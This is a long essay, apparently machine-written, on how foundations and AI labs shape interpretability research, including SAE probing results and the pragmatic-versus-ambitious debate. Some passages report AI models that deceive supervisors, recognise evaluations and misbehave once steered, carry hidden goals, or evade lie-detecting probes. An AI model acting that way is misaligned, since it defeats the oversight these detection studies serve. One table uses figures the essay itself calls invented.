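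Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* first gave the total funding as $14,459,002. Open Philanthropy revised this figure to $15,700,072 in March 2024, and Good Ventures updated it to $16,604,737 in May 2025. The latest total covers all 24 recipients, with no separate amount for interpretability.

The six came from different research traditions. Belinkov had written a well-known review of probes, Fong worked on explaining image classifiers, and Ganguli came from physics and theoretical neuroscience. A student in one of their groups would probably have read quite different papers from Nanda's trainees in 2023–24, who mostly discussed Anthropic's papers.

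Open Philanthropy continued to support Bau for years. It recommended $562,128 over two years for his research on interpreting language models, and *Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research* records a later grant of $1,095,017, also over two years. Grants this large let a professor hire several people and pursue one line of research for longer than a fellowship lasts.

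At least three grantees from the 2022 batch have since worked at Anthropic: Grosse; Samuel Bowman of New York University, whose grant was for research on human feedback; and Monte MacDiarmid, whom Open Philanthropy originally listed without an institution. Samuel Marks, who now mentors interpretability fellows at Anthropic, had a grant of $116,072 in September 2023 to work in Bau's laboratory, according to Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research*.

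A foundation can fund research outside the labs, and a lab can then hire the researcher. This makes the foundation a weaker counterweight to the labs, but it also means some of what Anthropic's mentors teach may have started in universities. Four people are too small a sample to show how often this happens, and Bau is still at Northeastern.

### The 2025 call

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months. Applicants started with a 300-word expression of interest, and most grants were to be between $50,000 and $5 million. The money could pay for computing, a single project, a new organisation or a new professor's laboratory. Open Philanthropy encouraged people to apply for laboratory funding even if they thought they might go into industry instead, which put it in competition with the AI labs for researchers.

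Open Philanthropy's call for proposals covered 21 research areas, seven of them under the heading of model transparency. It marked eight of the 21 as the areas it was most eager to fund and three as areas where it would set a high bar. It advised applicants choosing between areas to avoid those three and ideally pick one of the eight. Open Philanthropy (2025) set out the conditions for each area in a guide for applicants.

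| Area | Mark | What the applicant had to offer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications of white-box techniques | Star | A comparison with the strongest black-box methods |
| Activation monitoring, mostly with probes | None | A comparison with a strong alternative, such as a model trained or prompted to do the same job |
| Finding feature representations | None | A stated weakness of SAEs and similar methods that the project would tackle |
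| Toy models | None | A puzzle about large models to explain, or a small network worth taking apart |
| Interpretability benchmarks | None | No fixed condition, but a preference for realistic tests |
| Externalizing reasoning | None | A way to train a model that is weak unless it reasons in writing |
| More transparent architectures | Dagger | A working language model, and evidence that it is easier to interpret |

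The call included interpretability, but it wasn't the favourite subject. Four of the five areas in adversarial machine learning, which includes searching for inputs that make a model misbehave, had stars, compared with only one of the seven transparency areas. This gave researchers who could happily work on either subject some reason to leave interpretability.

Another starred area, under a different heading, depends on a model's internals. It covers estimating how often a model will do something too rare for testers to see in an ordinary sample. Open Philanthropy based this area on a paper by Wu and Hilton of ARC, the theory-focused non-profit that takes MATS fellows, so at least one starred area came from outside the labs.

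### What the baselines require

White-box techniques use a model's weights or activations. Open Philanthropy said that people had found few cases in which these techniques outperformed black-box methods, and it wanted to know whether there were more. Applicants were to set a goal, such as making a model less biased, and specify what data and model access each method could use. They would then try the best white-box and black-box methods, and perhaps combinations of the two.

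The foundation's own example was a disappointing result for interpretability. Researchers at Anthropic had turned SAE features up and down to reduce a model's bias, but this worked no better than careful prompting, which is much cheaper. If a project had reported only that the features changed the model's answers, without comparing this method to prompting, it would have looked like a success.

Losing to a baseline didn't rule a method out. Wu and Hilton had compared two ways of estimating the probability of a rare output. The first is importance sampling. Instead of drawing inputs from the distribution p that one cares about, the tester draws them from another distribution, q, in which the rare output is more common. She then corrects for the change:

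P(rare output) ≈ average of [1 if the output occurs, 0 otherwise] × p(x)/q(x)

Activation extrapolation uses a model's activations on ordinary inputs to estimate the probability of activations that would produce a rare output. Importance sampling, which Open Philanthropy classed as black-box, gave better results, but the foundation was more excited about funding work on activation extrapolation. Importance sampling requires the tester to find some inputs that trigger the behaviour, and if the behaviour is rare or complicated enough, she may never find any.

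In activation monitoring, a researcher with plenty of labelled examples was to use the same model, fine-tuned on those examples as a classifier, as the baseline for her probe. If labels were scarce, the baseline could be a model given only instructions. A probe that did worse than the baseline could still be worth having if the two together did better than the baseline alone.

Open Philanthropy also preferred probes that react when a model is about to produce a falsehood over probes that sort true input sentences from false ones. It gave Marks and Tegmark's work as an example of the second kind. A researcher building on that study would therefore do better to propose a test on what models say than another test on statements about cities.

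These conditions favour pragmatic interpretability. A researcher studying how a model adds numbers has no obvious prompt to compare her method with, because the explanation is the result. She could still apply under toy models or feature representations, where Open Philanthropy didn't ask for a black-box comparison. Under toy models, it offered to support people who wanted to reverse-engineer small networks completely, which is about as ambitious as interpretability gets, though on a small scale. It hoped these networks would be test cases for methods that researchers could later use on large ones.

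### Moving beyond sparse autoencoders

Open Philanthropy called SAEs and their descendants a significant breakthrough but listed several problems with them. SAEs leave persistent errors that seem to matter, and they often split a general concept into many narrow ones. Their training penalty also assumes that only a few features are active at a time, which may be false for some features.

It wanted applicants to challenge these assumptions. One suggestion was to look for features that an SAE misses because the model doesn't represent each of them as a single direction. Another was to take apart the model's weights instead of its activations, an approach Dan Braun, who defended ambitious research above, had helped develop. The weights carry out the model's computation, and studying one layer's activations at a time might never reveal the real units of that computation.

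The foundation accepted "thoughtful modifications" of SAEs but said that, other things being equal, it was more likely to fund something substantially different. It said it didn't want too much attention on a small part of the research landscape, which is close to Casper's worry about narrowing. Under this call, an applicant with an untested way of finding features that aren't directions had a better chance of a grant than one with a new penalty that improves an SAE's score by 3%, even though the second applicant is much more likely to have a paper in six months.

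A funder's preference for new approaches can widen a field, but it also steers researchers. An SAE specialist who believes that small improvements will eventually solve the problem has to describe her work as a bigger departure from existing methods than it is, or apply for funding elsewhere.

Open Philanthropy was much less open to building networks that are interpretable from the start, an approach Casper thought the safety community had neglected. It said the subject had long held "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and that its staff might lack the expertise to tell good proposals from bad ones. Applicants also had to produce a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, which is very small by current standards. The researcher who found no mentor for this idea in Anthropic's fellowship would therefore have struggled to get funding from Open Philanthropy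 too.

Staff expertise also affected the rest of the list. Open Philanthropy drew it up with technical advisers and admitted that it was biased toward areas its evaluators knew. It warned readers not to treat the list as a ranking of importance, but people who need money will partly do so. The call gives some support to Akash's suspicion that newcomers take on the interests of the people who select them, even where no company is involved.

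### Grants since the call

Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made over $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. That is about four times the budget of the Alignment Project, the UK fund that several developers back. The grants cover far more than interpretability.

In April 2025 the foundation gave Stanford $743,500 for interpretability research led by Christopher Potts, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Interpretability Research*, a copy of the funder's own record. Potts is one of the academics behind the work closely related to causal scrubbing, and the kind of academic whom the safety community had supposedly ignored. The grant came in the month the call closed, so it may have had a separate origin, but either way the foundation was funding work that began outside the labs' school.

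Another grant gave Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas at Harvard $1 million over two years. According to Longterm Wiki's *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research*, the grant was for research into how far language models have formed internal models of the user and of themselves. Both researchers have worked at Google, so a university grant can still go to people with a history at an AI developer.

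More recent awards have concentrated on deception. George Washington University's *New Research Aims to Curb Deception in AI Systems* (2026) reports $820,000 from Coefficient Giving for Shi Feng, who also has funding from Schmidt Sciences. He studies when and how models learn to mislead the people supervising them. The same two funders support Thilo Hagendorff at Stuttgart. He studies deceptive behaviour in AI agents and ways to detect when a reasoning model has recognised that it is being tested, according to University of Stuttgart's *IRIS3D Group Leader, Dr. Hagendorff, Receives Funding for Research on AI Safety* (2026).

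Researchers could do much of this work without recording a model's activations. Coefficient Giving also funds projects further from interpretability. University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) describes a $412,500 grant for making AI agents safer and more reliable. If a funder's goal is to detect deception, interpretability projects have to compete for funding with every other way of detecting it.

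### Schmidt Sciences' pilot

Schmidt Sciences has funded some interpretability research within its broader safety programmes. Its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* features a project that used mechanistic interpretability to check whether a model had already seen a test's questions. Other awards supported work on the reasoning that models write out. Stanford University's *Vasilis Syrgkanis receives Schmidt Sciences Science of Trustworthy AI award* describes one for making this written reasoning match how the model reached its answer. Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) describes a $300,000 project on when models, like people, reason toward a conclusion they favour.

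Schmidt Sciences first planned a contest for its interpretability programme. Its *AI Interpretability* described the design in February 2026. Red teams would produce models that behaved deceptively, and blue teams would have to discover the deceptive behaviour without knowing in advance what to look for. The design resembles Casper's test with planted Trojans, and it prevents a common form of self-deception, in which researchers find the feature they expected because they knew which examples to check.

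A call for ordinary research grants followed in spring 2026. Schmidt Sciences offered between $300,000 and $1 million for projects of one to three years, with access to its own computing for applicants who preferred that to cash. Universities, national laboratories and non-profits could apply until 26 May, with decisions due that summer.

Every project had to help detect or reduce deceptive behaviour in language models. Schmidt Sciences counts a model as deceptive when its output or actions contradict what it internally represents as true or as the best action. To test a detector against this definition, a researcher first has to establish what the model represents as true. She might ask it a question in a neutral setting, check that it answers correctly, and then pressure it to answer differently. If it does, the new answer is probably a lie, and she can see whether the detector catches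 it.

Schmidt Sciences wanted tools that outperform methods with no access to the weights. This is stricter than Open Philanthropy's rule, which required only a comparison. But Schmidt Sciences also invited negative results, such as a demonstration that ordinary fine-tuning consistently beats every steering method based on interpretability. Someone who doubts that interpretability helps could therefore reasonably apply.

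The foundation called the programme a pilot and said that signs of meaningful progress might lead to a much larger investment. This gives grantees who want the field to get that money an opposing, though weaker, incentive to find that something works. A well-designed negative result may disappoint a researcher's colleagues even if it helps her career.

Research on how to train SAEs was out of scope unless the applicant also measured the effect on monitoring or steering. For example, a proposal for an SAE that reconstructs activations more accurately would not qualify on that basis alone. It would become eligible if the researcher added an experiment comparing a detector built on the SAE's features with a second model that reads the transcripts. She may still study the same subject, but she will spend part of the grant differently, and an SAE designed to catch lies may be a poor one for studying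 arithmetic.

Schmidt Sciences' pilot is also narrower than Open Philanthropy's call, which had suggested using model internals to bring out a model's hidden capabilities or to find inputs that make it misbehave. The pilot excluded both unless the work also dealt explicitly with deception. But in its wider 2026 call on trustworthy AI, Schmidt Sciences offered up to $5 million or more for projects on questions such as how training produces internal representations of goals, and when altering features or circuits works better than ordinary training. A team interested in fundamentals had a better chance under that call, provided it could connect them to a safety problem.

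### Where the funders and the labs agree

The funders and the labs agree most closely about lie detection. OpenAI asked for an "AI lie detector" in December 2023. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2025 that an accurate one would make it possible to catch many other kinds of bad behaviour, and Schmidt Sciences built its 2026 pilot around the idea. Probes are the usual method. Anthropic used them as an example when it announced its fellowship in December 2024, and Open Philanthropy referred applicants to an Anthropic post on why activation monitoring is worth studying.

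That reference is direct evidence that a lab's ideas entered a foundation's call for proposals, but it doesn't show that the foundation would otherwise have left probes out. The foundation was also less enthusiastic about probes than a funder simply copying Anthropic would have been. At the time, it thought nobody had yet proved them useful for realistic oversight, and it did not star the area.

The funders seem to hold much the same view of baselines as Conmy and Nanda, who both mentor in MATS. They all want a newcomer to prove that looking inside the model was worth the effort.

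Anthropic and Open Philanthropy agreed less about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Anthropic's fellowship announcement included an example on SAEs months before Open Philanthropy asked applicants to diversify. This difference is hard to explain if the foundation took its methods from Anthropic, though some researchers inside the labs had doubts about SAEs too.

Open Philanthropy also encouraged work on toy models and mathematical theory, which gave outsiders more freedom than they had with most lab mentors. But a lab was more supportive of transparent architectures, an unfashionable idea. In November 2025, OpenAI published research in which it trained small language models with nearly all their weights set to zero, so that their circuits would be easier to trace. Earlier that year, Open Philanthropy had set a high bar for funding outsiders who wanted to do the same kind of work.

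Philanthropic foundations share many of the labs' goals but have their own opinions about methods. A researcher with an unusual way to detect deception in models has a fair chance of getting their funding, but one who doesn't think deception or loss of control is the main problem has a much smaller chance.

### Investments in the labs

Some of the people behind the philanthropic money have also invested in a lab. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it said Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had led the round and that Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt had also invested. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, set up Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's partner foundation. Tallinn supports AI safety organisations through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

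An investor who keeps his shares in Anthropic gains if the company does well. He might therefore prefer to fund research that makes its models easier to sell, or be reluctant to fund work that embarrasses it. He can give up the personal gain by donating the shares to a charity, but some of the problem remains, because the charity has more to spend when Anthropic's value goes up.

The calls show little sign of such a bias. Open Philanthropy's favourite areas included searching for behaviour that developers had explicitly tried to prevent, and it said that current techniques did not reliably make models obey their developers' rules. The best-known example it gave of SAEs falling short came from Anthropic, and it steered applicants away from a method Anthropic had committed heavily to. Schmidt Sciences offered to fund evidence that interpretability tools don't beat ordinary training. A donor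 who wanted to protect Anthropic's reputation for interpretability would be unlikely to set these terms.

Finding a fault in a model helps the company fix it, so a shareholder and a donor with no financial stake could both want the research. They would be more likely to disagree about work that lowers a lab's value even after the company has responded to it, such as evidence for strict limits on selling its models. A foundation's calls for technical research are little evidence of how it would treat such work, so they don't rule out the possibility that a financial stake affects what it funds.

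Philanthropic funders and the labs agree more because of a shared outlook than because of financial stakes. Open Philanthropy told applicants that it was especially concerned about AI systems developing their own goals that conflict with those of developers and users. Many people on the labs' safety teams share this fear and would probably fund similar work even if they had no stake in any company. That outlook can also lead to investment, since someone who worries about AI might back the company they think will be most careful.

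The people who run the foundations' programmes often come from the same circles as the researchers they fund. MATS lists a former Apollo Research research scientist among Coefficient Giving's staff. The foundation also takes MATS fellows as junior grantmakers, who may write part of a future call for proposals under a mentor's guidance after reading the literature and consulting outside experts. It counts earlier participation in a safety mentorship programme in an applicant's favour. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures supply nearly all of MATS's cash, so a fellow they fund can help decide what the next applicants must promise to do. These ties make funders and applicants more likely to overlook the same things, even without a conflict of interest.

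### Donations from lab staff

Lab employees are becoming donors. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that Anthropic's co-founders had all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that other staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company had promised to match. Only part of this money will go to AI safety, and only part of that to interpretability, but even a small share would be a lot for a field in which $1 million is a large grant.

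EA Funds expects a lot of philanthropic money to arrive soon, so it is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and starting a Transformative AI Fund with a full-time team. Wealth from AI companies is an obvious possible source of the money.

Employees who give directly to researchers they know are likely to favour work that resembles their own. They can also recognise good technical ideas that a generalist would miss. If they give through a fund whose managers choose the projects, their tastes matter less, much as in the developers' pooled schemes. Either way, the amount they can give depends heavily on the value of their shares. An interpretability group that depends on these gifts could lose its budget after a bad year for Anthropic, even if nobody at the company has commented on its research.

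### Public and general science money

Researchers funded from outside this circle tend to ask different questions. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology put $20 million into TRAILS, a group of four universities that study trustworthy AI. In August 2026, *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition* (Ventsias, 2026) described the group's five newest projects, which received between $40,000 and $160,000 each. One will test whether explanations that fit people's values rebuild their trust after an AI failure better than technical details do. The TRAILS team is studying how an explanation affects the person who hears it, while an interpretability researcher would first want to know whether the explanation is correct.

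General science prizes can fund interpretability work that begins in other fields. Harvard Gazette's *Aramont Fellowships give scientists freedom to concentrate on high-risk, high-reward research* (2026) lists SueYeon Chung, a physicist who studies how patterns of neural activity give rise to intelligent behaviour, among ten winners from across the sciences. She hopes to find principles that apply to both brains and AI systems, and to use them to make AI interpretable. Her project could win without beating a black-box baseline or detecting when a model lies. But few interpretability researchers can count on such prizes, because they compete with people who work on cancer and quantum computers.

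The clearest government contribution is the roughly $9 million that the NSF has put into the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that Bau and his colleagues built for running experiments on large open-weight models. Bau has also had foundation funding, which was for work on a particular subject. Other researchers can use NDIF to examine the inside of a large model and study their own questions.

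## Whether outside researchers follow when a lab changes direction

In 2026 Schmidt Sciences declined to fund research on training SAEs unless applicants measured its effect on monitoring or steering. Google DeepMind had stopped prioritizing such research a year earlier, so the foundation may have followed the lab, or both may have responded to the same disappointing results. The history of SAEs is useful for telling these explanations apart because one lab lost confidence in the method while another kept building on it.

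### How sparse autoencoders spread

Early work on SAEs came from both inside and outside the frontier labs, so outsiders were not copying a lab project. SAEs are a form of dictionary learning, an older technique that Arora and colleagues had already applied to language in 2018. In 2023, two papers published within a few weeks of each other showed that SAEs could pull recognisable features out of a language model. One was by Cunningham and colleagues, who worked outside the frontier labs, and the other was by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic.

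The labs then had the resources to try sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on much larger models. In April 2024, *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (Nanda, 2024) listed the team's two main goals as scaling SAEs up and doing more basic science on them. Anthropic published its SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet the next month, OpenAI trained some on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for its Gemma models, for outsiders to download.

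By early 2025, Open Philanthropy was telling applicants that many researchers were working hard on modified SAEs. Its examples included papers from all three labs, but also one by Braun and one by Dunefsky, who had been a fellow in Nanda's stream.

Outside researchers had a practical reason to work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), whatever they thought of the labs, because anyone could try to improve an SAE's score. A student could change the training penalty, train a new SAE, and check whether it reconstructed the model's activations more accurately with the same number of active features. If it did, she had enough for a paper, even if nobody knew how the added accuracy would be useful.

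### Google DeepMind's test

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study of SAEs that did not use this score. They tested whether SAEs helped detect prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful, a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability. Some of these prompts contained jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a model's safety training.

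The team expected SAEs to do well when the prompts differed from the training examples. An ordinary linear probe gives every activation a weight:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

With thousands of weights to adjust, it can easily learn an accidental difference between the harmful and harmless examples. A sparse SAE probe uses only k of the SAE's features:

score = v₁f₁ + … + vₖfₖ

If those features stand for concepts like violence or danger, a probe that uses only a few of them should have to learn the real difference.

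The team trained its probes on 4,046 examples, using activations from layer 20 of a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters. It held out two jailbreaks for a final test of 3,850 examples, which also came from different datasets. Some of the harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count.

The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

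| Detector | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Probe on one SAE feature | Could not fit the training examples | Worse than the linear probe, though the best came close in some cases |
| Probe on about 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's approximation of the activations | Less than 0.003 below the linear probe | About 0.04 to 0.05 below the linear probe |

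One probable cause, suggested by the last row, is that the SAE discarded useful information. The probe in that row used only what the SAE had kept, and it did worse on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its training data. A feature for question marks separated the two training sets well, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this difference before the comparison. Without the SAE, the linear probe might have learned to rely on question marks and then failed on new prompts, so the table somewhat understates how useful SAEs were. The team thought it could probably have found the flaw by other means, given more time.

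The team was less sure why the SAE probes lost. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts. The SAEs may have missed the relevant concepts, or their features for accidental clues may have been as clean as their features for real ones. In hindsight, the team doubted that even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe at this task.

Smith and colleagues said this result, from one task on one family of models, would not have changed their direction on its own. They also cited poor results from other groups on removing knowledge from a model and on steering. Apollo Research had also found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat other methods.

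The team therefore made fundamental SAE research a lower priority and guessed that the field had invested too much in it. It still recommended using SAEs to explore puzzling behaviour and datasets, and wanted people to study why SAEs fail. But it thought related methods, including transcoders, were also unlikely to transform interpretability soon.

Anthropic published its attribution graphs, which rely on transcoders, in the same month. Outside researchers who wanted to follow a lab's direction in spring 2025 would have had to choose between labs.

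### The argument for pragmatic interpretability

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team went further and announced that it had given up ambitious reverse engineering for a pragmatic approach. It called on more people who shared its goals, "both in industry and academia", to do the same. The next day, Nanda presented the idea in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, at an event run by the non-profit FAR.AI.

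The team argues from its purpose, which is to help the arrival of human-level AI go well, and it values understanding a model if that contributes to this goal. It claims that interpretability researchers easily fool themselves about whether they are making progress, and uses its own work on SAEs as the example. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and in the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper it learned little about whether they could do what it hoped. Errors went down, but nobody could say how small an error had to be before an SAE was useful.

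The team's remedy is a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that stands in for something a researcher will need to do with future ones. For example, if she eventually wants to know whether a powerful model is pursuing a secret goal, a colleague could train a small model with a hidden goal for her to find. If success wouldn't persuade her that she had made progress on the real problem, she should choose another task.

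The team advises researchers to try the simplest method first, which is also Nanda's advice to applicants to his MATS stream. Researchers can still explore out of curiosity, but they should set a time limit, often about two weeks, and then look for a task on which their discovery makes a difference.

The team's main example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had behaved perfectly in the company's existing alignment tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, and the model then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. SAEs did no better than this simple steering method, although people had hoped for years that SAEs would find cleaner directions.

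This is a good argument for partial understanding because Lindsey's team learned something important without reverse-engineering Claude. It is weaker as advice to outsiders because nobody outside Anthropic could have altered Claude's activations. Google DeepMind's team said that it had mostly left its own advantages out of the argument, and that simple methods suit outsiders particularly well because they need less computing power.

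Lindsey agrees with much of this but disagrees about method. According to the team's account, his group of five starts with an interesting question and tries features, probes and steering until it works out what is going on. He finds an objective task useful for checking the answer at the end, but not much help before then. Anthropic therefore moved towards practical problems without dropping features or attribution graphs.

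### Objections to the pragmatic approach

One commenter on the December announcement thought that constantly asking how research will be useful leads people away from important science. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have had even less chance if they had considered only plans that might work within ten years. The commenter later clarified that they thought pragmatic interpretability was more principled than most of the safety research they were complaining about.

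Another commenter replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that many people think such improvements can substantially reduce the risks from AI. Someone else pointed out that scientific curiosity also produced the AI systems that everyone was now worried about.

Google DeepMind's team accepted that undirected research might produce the biggest discoveries and wanted some people to keep doing it, though its members disagreed about how much there should be. They thought researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it, so the next person deciding what to study should probably lean towards practical work. That claim depends on how many people are doing each kind of work, which the team admitted it found hard to judge.

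Gao (2025), a researcher at another lab, made the most detailed case for ambitious interpretability in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compared pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a small clue, while a proper debugger lets the programmer see at once that several of her assumptions were wrong. Gao also argued that future AI may be very different from today's models, and that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

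Gao disputed the idea that ambitious research lacks feedback. One test is to replace all of a model's activations with their averages, except those in the circuit that supposedly explains a behaviour, and see whether the behaviour survives. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, to explain one simple behaviour in an existing model. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledged that the comparison isn't quite fair, because they had trained their models to be easy to interpret.

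Every existing interpretability method scores zero on the strictest tests Gao can think of. He takes this as a sign that there is plenty of room to measure progress. It is also a particular problem for outsiders, because newcomers need publications to get a job, and passing a slightly stricter test than anyone before them may produce a result that looks no more exciting than an old one. Gao proposes that the field value rigour more.

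A commenter replied that full understanding is impossible because no one can hold all the detail of a large model in their head, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out any hidden structure that could change the answer. If Gao would settle for a good but incomplete explanation, the commenter didn't see why he called that ambitious. Still, the commenter liked most of the projects Gao listed and wanted the field to continue them.

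Another reader supported ambitious work for a different reason. A developer that uses a probe to decide which version of a model to keep will favour versions that evade the probe, and UK AISI raises a similar risk about training models against lie detectors. A researcher who understood what caused the bad behaviour could fix the cause, and might be harder for the model to fool. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?*, another reply to the debate, raises a similar doubt, because ambitious work could in theory produce guarantees that a model is honest, while pragmatic work may only make existing safety plans somewhat better.

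*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* distinguishes between judging interpretability work by whether researchers learned something real about a model and judging it by whether they improved a chosen metric. An interpretability researcher who competes on the metric has the extra work of recording and analysing activations, while her rivals can just write better prompts. If she loses, her project ends, even if she had discovered how the model represents time. Over the years, the field would keep the methods that beat the baselines at the expense of those that produced understanding.

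The essay's example is a method that trains one language model to describe another's activations in words. The description can include information the activations don't contain, so a safety team might read that a model suspected it was being tested when it didn't. A tool like this could do well on a benchmark for a while without explaining much.

Google DeepMind's team had anticipated part of this complaint. It said that a proxy task can simply be a prediction that would turn out false if the researcher had misunderstood the model. By that standard, the Dallas experiment succeeds even without beating a prompt, because swapping the features changed the model's answer as Lindsey and colleagues had predicted.

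Funders may be less flexible. Schmidt Sciences wanted tools that outperform methods without access to the weights, and a correct prediction about state capitals wouldn't meet that requirement. A grant reviewer can also compare two accuracy scores much faster than she can judge whether a researcher has understood something. The essay is therefore more convincing as a criticism of how others could apply the pragmatic approach than of the approach as the team described it.

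### Who moved first

Open Philanthropy launched its call on 6 February 2025, the month before Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their results on SAEs. In the call, Open Philanthropy asked for black-box baselines in some areas and warned applicants against "hill-climbing", meaning small improvements to an established score. Smith and colleagues used the same term when they advised people to stop concentrating on the standard SAE score. Open Philanthropy also suggested testing probes trained on SAE features, which Smith and colleagues were doing.

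The foundation can't have been following the announcement, which hadn't been made yet. It may have heard about the team's doubts privately, as its staff and technical advisers know many of the same people. But it also had published evidence, including Anthropic's finding that SAE features reduced bias no better than careful prompting did. If that finding influenced the foundation, it was responding to a result Anthropic had published against its own method rather than copying Anthropic's decision, since Anthropic itself carried on with SAEs.

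Newcomers were also ahead of the announcement, though with a lab mentor's help. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on many datasets and under difficult conditions, such as few examples or wrong labels. Averaged over the datasets, SAE probes did worse than ordinary ones in each condition. The SAEs also helped find accidental clues and badly labelled data, but simple methods gave similar results.

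Kantamneni and Engels did their work on SAE probing in Nanda's MATS stream. They wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they "really wanted SAEs to win". Several times they got promising results, looked harder for a strong baseline, and found that the advantage disappeared. An earlier post of theirs was more positive.

Google DeepMind's team listed this paper among the parallel projects that had changed its mind. But Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote both the paper and the team's write-up, so the paper is not evidence that outsiders reached the same conclusion independently. It does show how influence could go both ways through MATS. The fellows probably learned to look for strong baselines from a lab researcher, and their results then helped change his lab's priorities. They also saw the case against SAEs develop months before a student elsewhere could read about it.

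*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a joint review by Sharkey and colleagues, further complicates the question of who followed whom. Smith and colleagues referred readers to it for the problems with SAEs. Three of its authors worked at Anthropic, two (Conmy and Nanda) at Google DeepMind, and six at Apollo Research. Others came from universities such as MIT and Harvard and from non-profits such as EleutherAI, FAR AI and METR.

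No single lab wrote the review's list of problems. Its authors included people who later lowered the priority of SAEs, people who kept using related methods, and people who had criticised both. They may not have had equal influence on the text, and a junior author might hesitate to contradict a well-known one. Still, an outside researcher who took up a problem from the list would not be following Google DeepMind or Anthropic alone.

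This also affects how to interpret Schmidt Sciences' decision. Its call was circulating by 23 March 2026, according to the University of California, Santa Cruz. That was 16 weeks after the December announcement, so the timing is consistent with the foundation following the lab. But Apollo had compiled the joint review for the foundation, so Schmidt Sciences had its own account of what was wrong with SAEs more than half a year before the announcement. In the call, Schmidt Sciences described supervised probes as the best current method of detecting deceptive behaviour. A funder with that view would probably have been cautious about funding better SAEs even without the announcement.

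There is some evidence that Google DeepMind followed outsiders. Its team said that Stephen Casper, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and the academic Jacob Steinhardt had already argued for broadly the same approach. The lab took nearly three years to accept much of what Casper had written in 2023, but it could then spread the idea much faster than he had.

One commenter, who had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years, attributed its long dominance to a "genius worship culture" around Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who pioneered the approach. If that is right, researchers could follow a lab's leading scientist without receiving money or advice from the lab. Even if a foundation increased its grants, most applicants might still propose work that interested Olah.

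The field didn't change direction all at once after March 2025. Outsiders kept training transcoders and extending attribution graphs, as described earlier. Nine months after its SAE results, Google DeepMind's team still had the impression that most interpretability researchers weren't taking a pragmatic approach. This is evidence against the idea that outsiders do whatever a lab recommends, though those who worked on attribution graphs could have been following Anthropic.

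The label "pragmatic interpretability" spread faster. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) gave it an entry and listed Nanda and Samuel Marks among the names associated with it. The list also included Dario Amodei and the philosopher David Chalmers, so being on it is weak evidence that a researcher has changed what they study.

### Comparing papers before and after an announcement

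Counting papers would be a better test than putting announcements in chronological order. For each interpretability paper, one could record when the project started, whether it used SAEs or a related method, and whether an author had received a fellowship, mentoring or a grant from a lab in the previous two years. The labs' disagreement in March 2025 would help with this test because outsiders with ties to Google DeepMind and those with ties to Anthropic could read the same evidence but had mentors with different priorities.

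The following numbers are invented. They compare projects started in the year before Google DeepMind's announcement with projects started in the year after it.

| Outside authors' ties (invented figures) | SAE projects before | SAE projects after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 20 of 40 (50%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | −25 points |
| Anthropic | 30 of 60 (50%) | 27 of 60 (45%) | −5 points |
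| No lab | 60 of 200 (30%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | −10 points |

SAEs became less popular in all three groups. Authors with no lab ties lost 10 points, which gives a rough idea of what would have happened to the others without a mentor or a grant. The extra change among those tied to Google DeepMind is

(25 − 50) − (20 − 30) = −15 points

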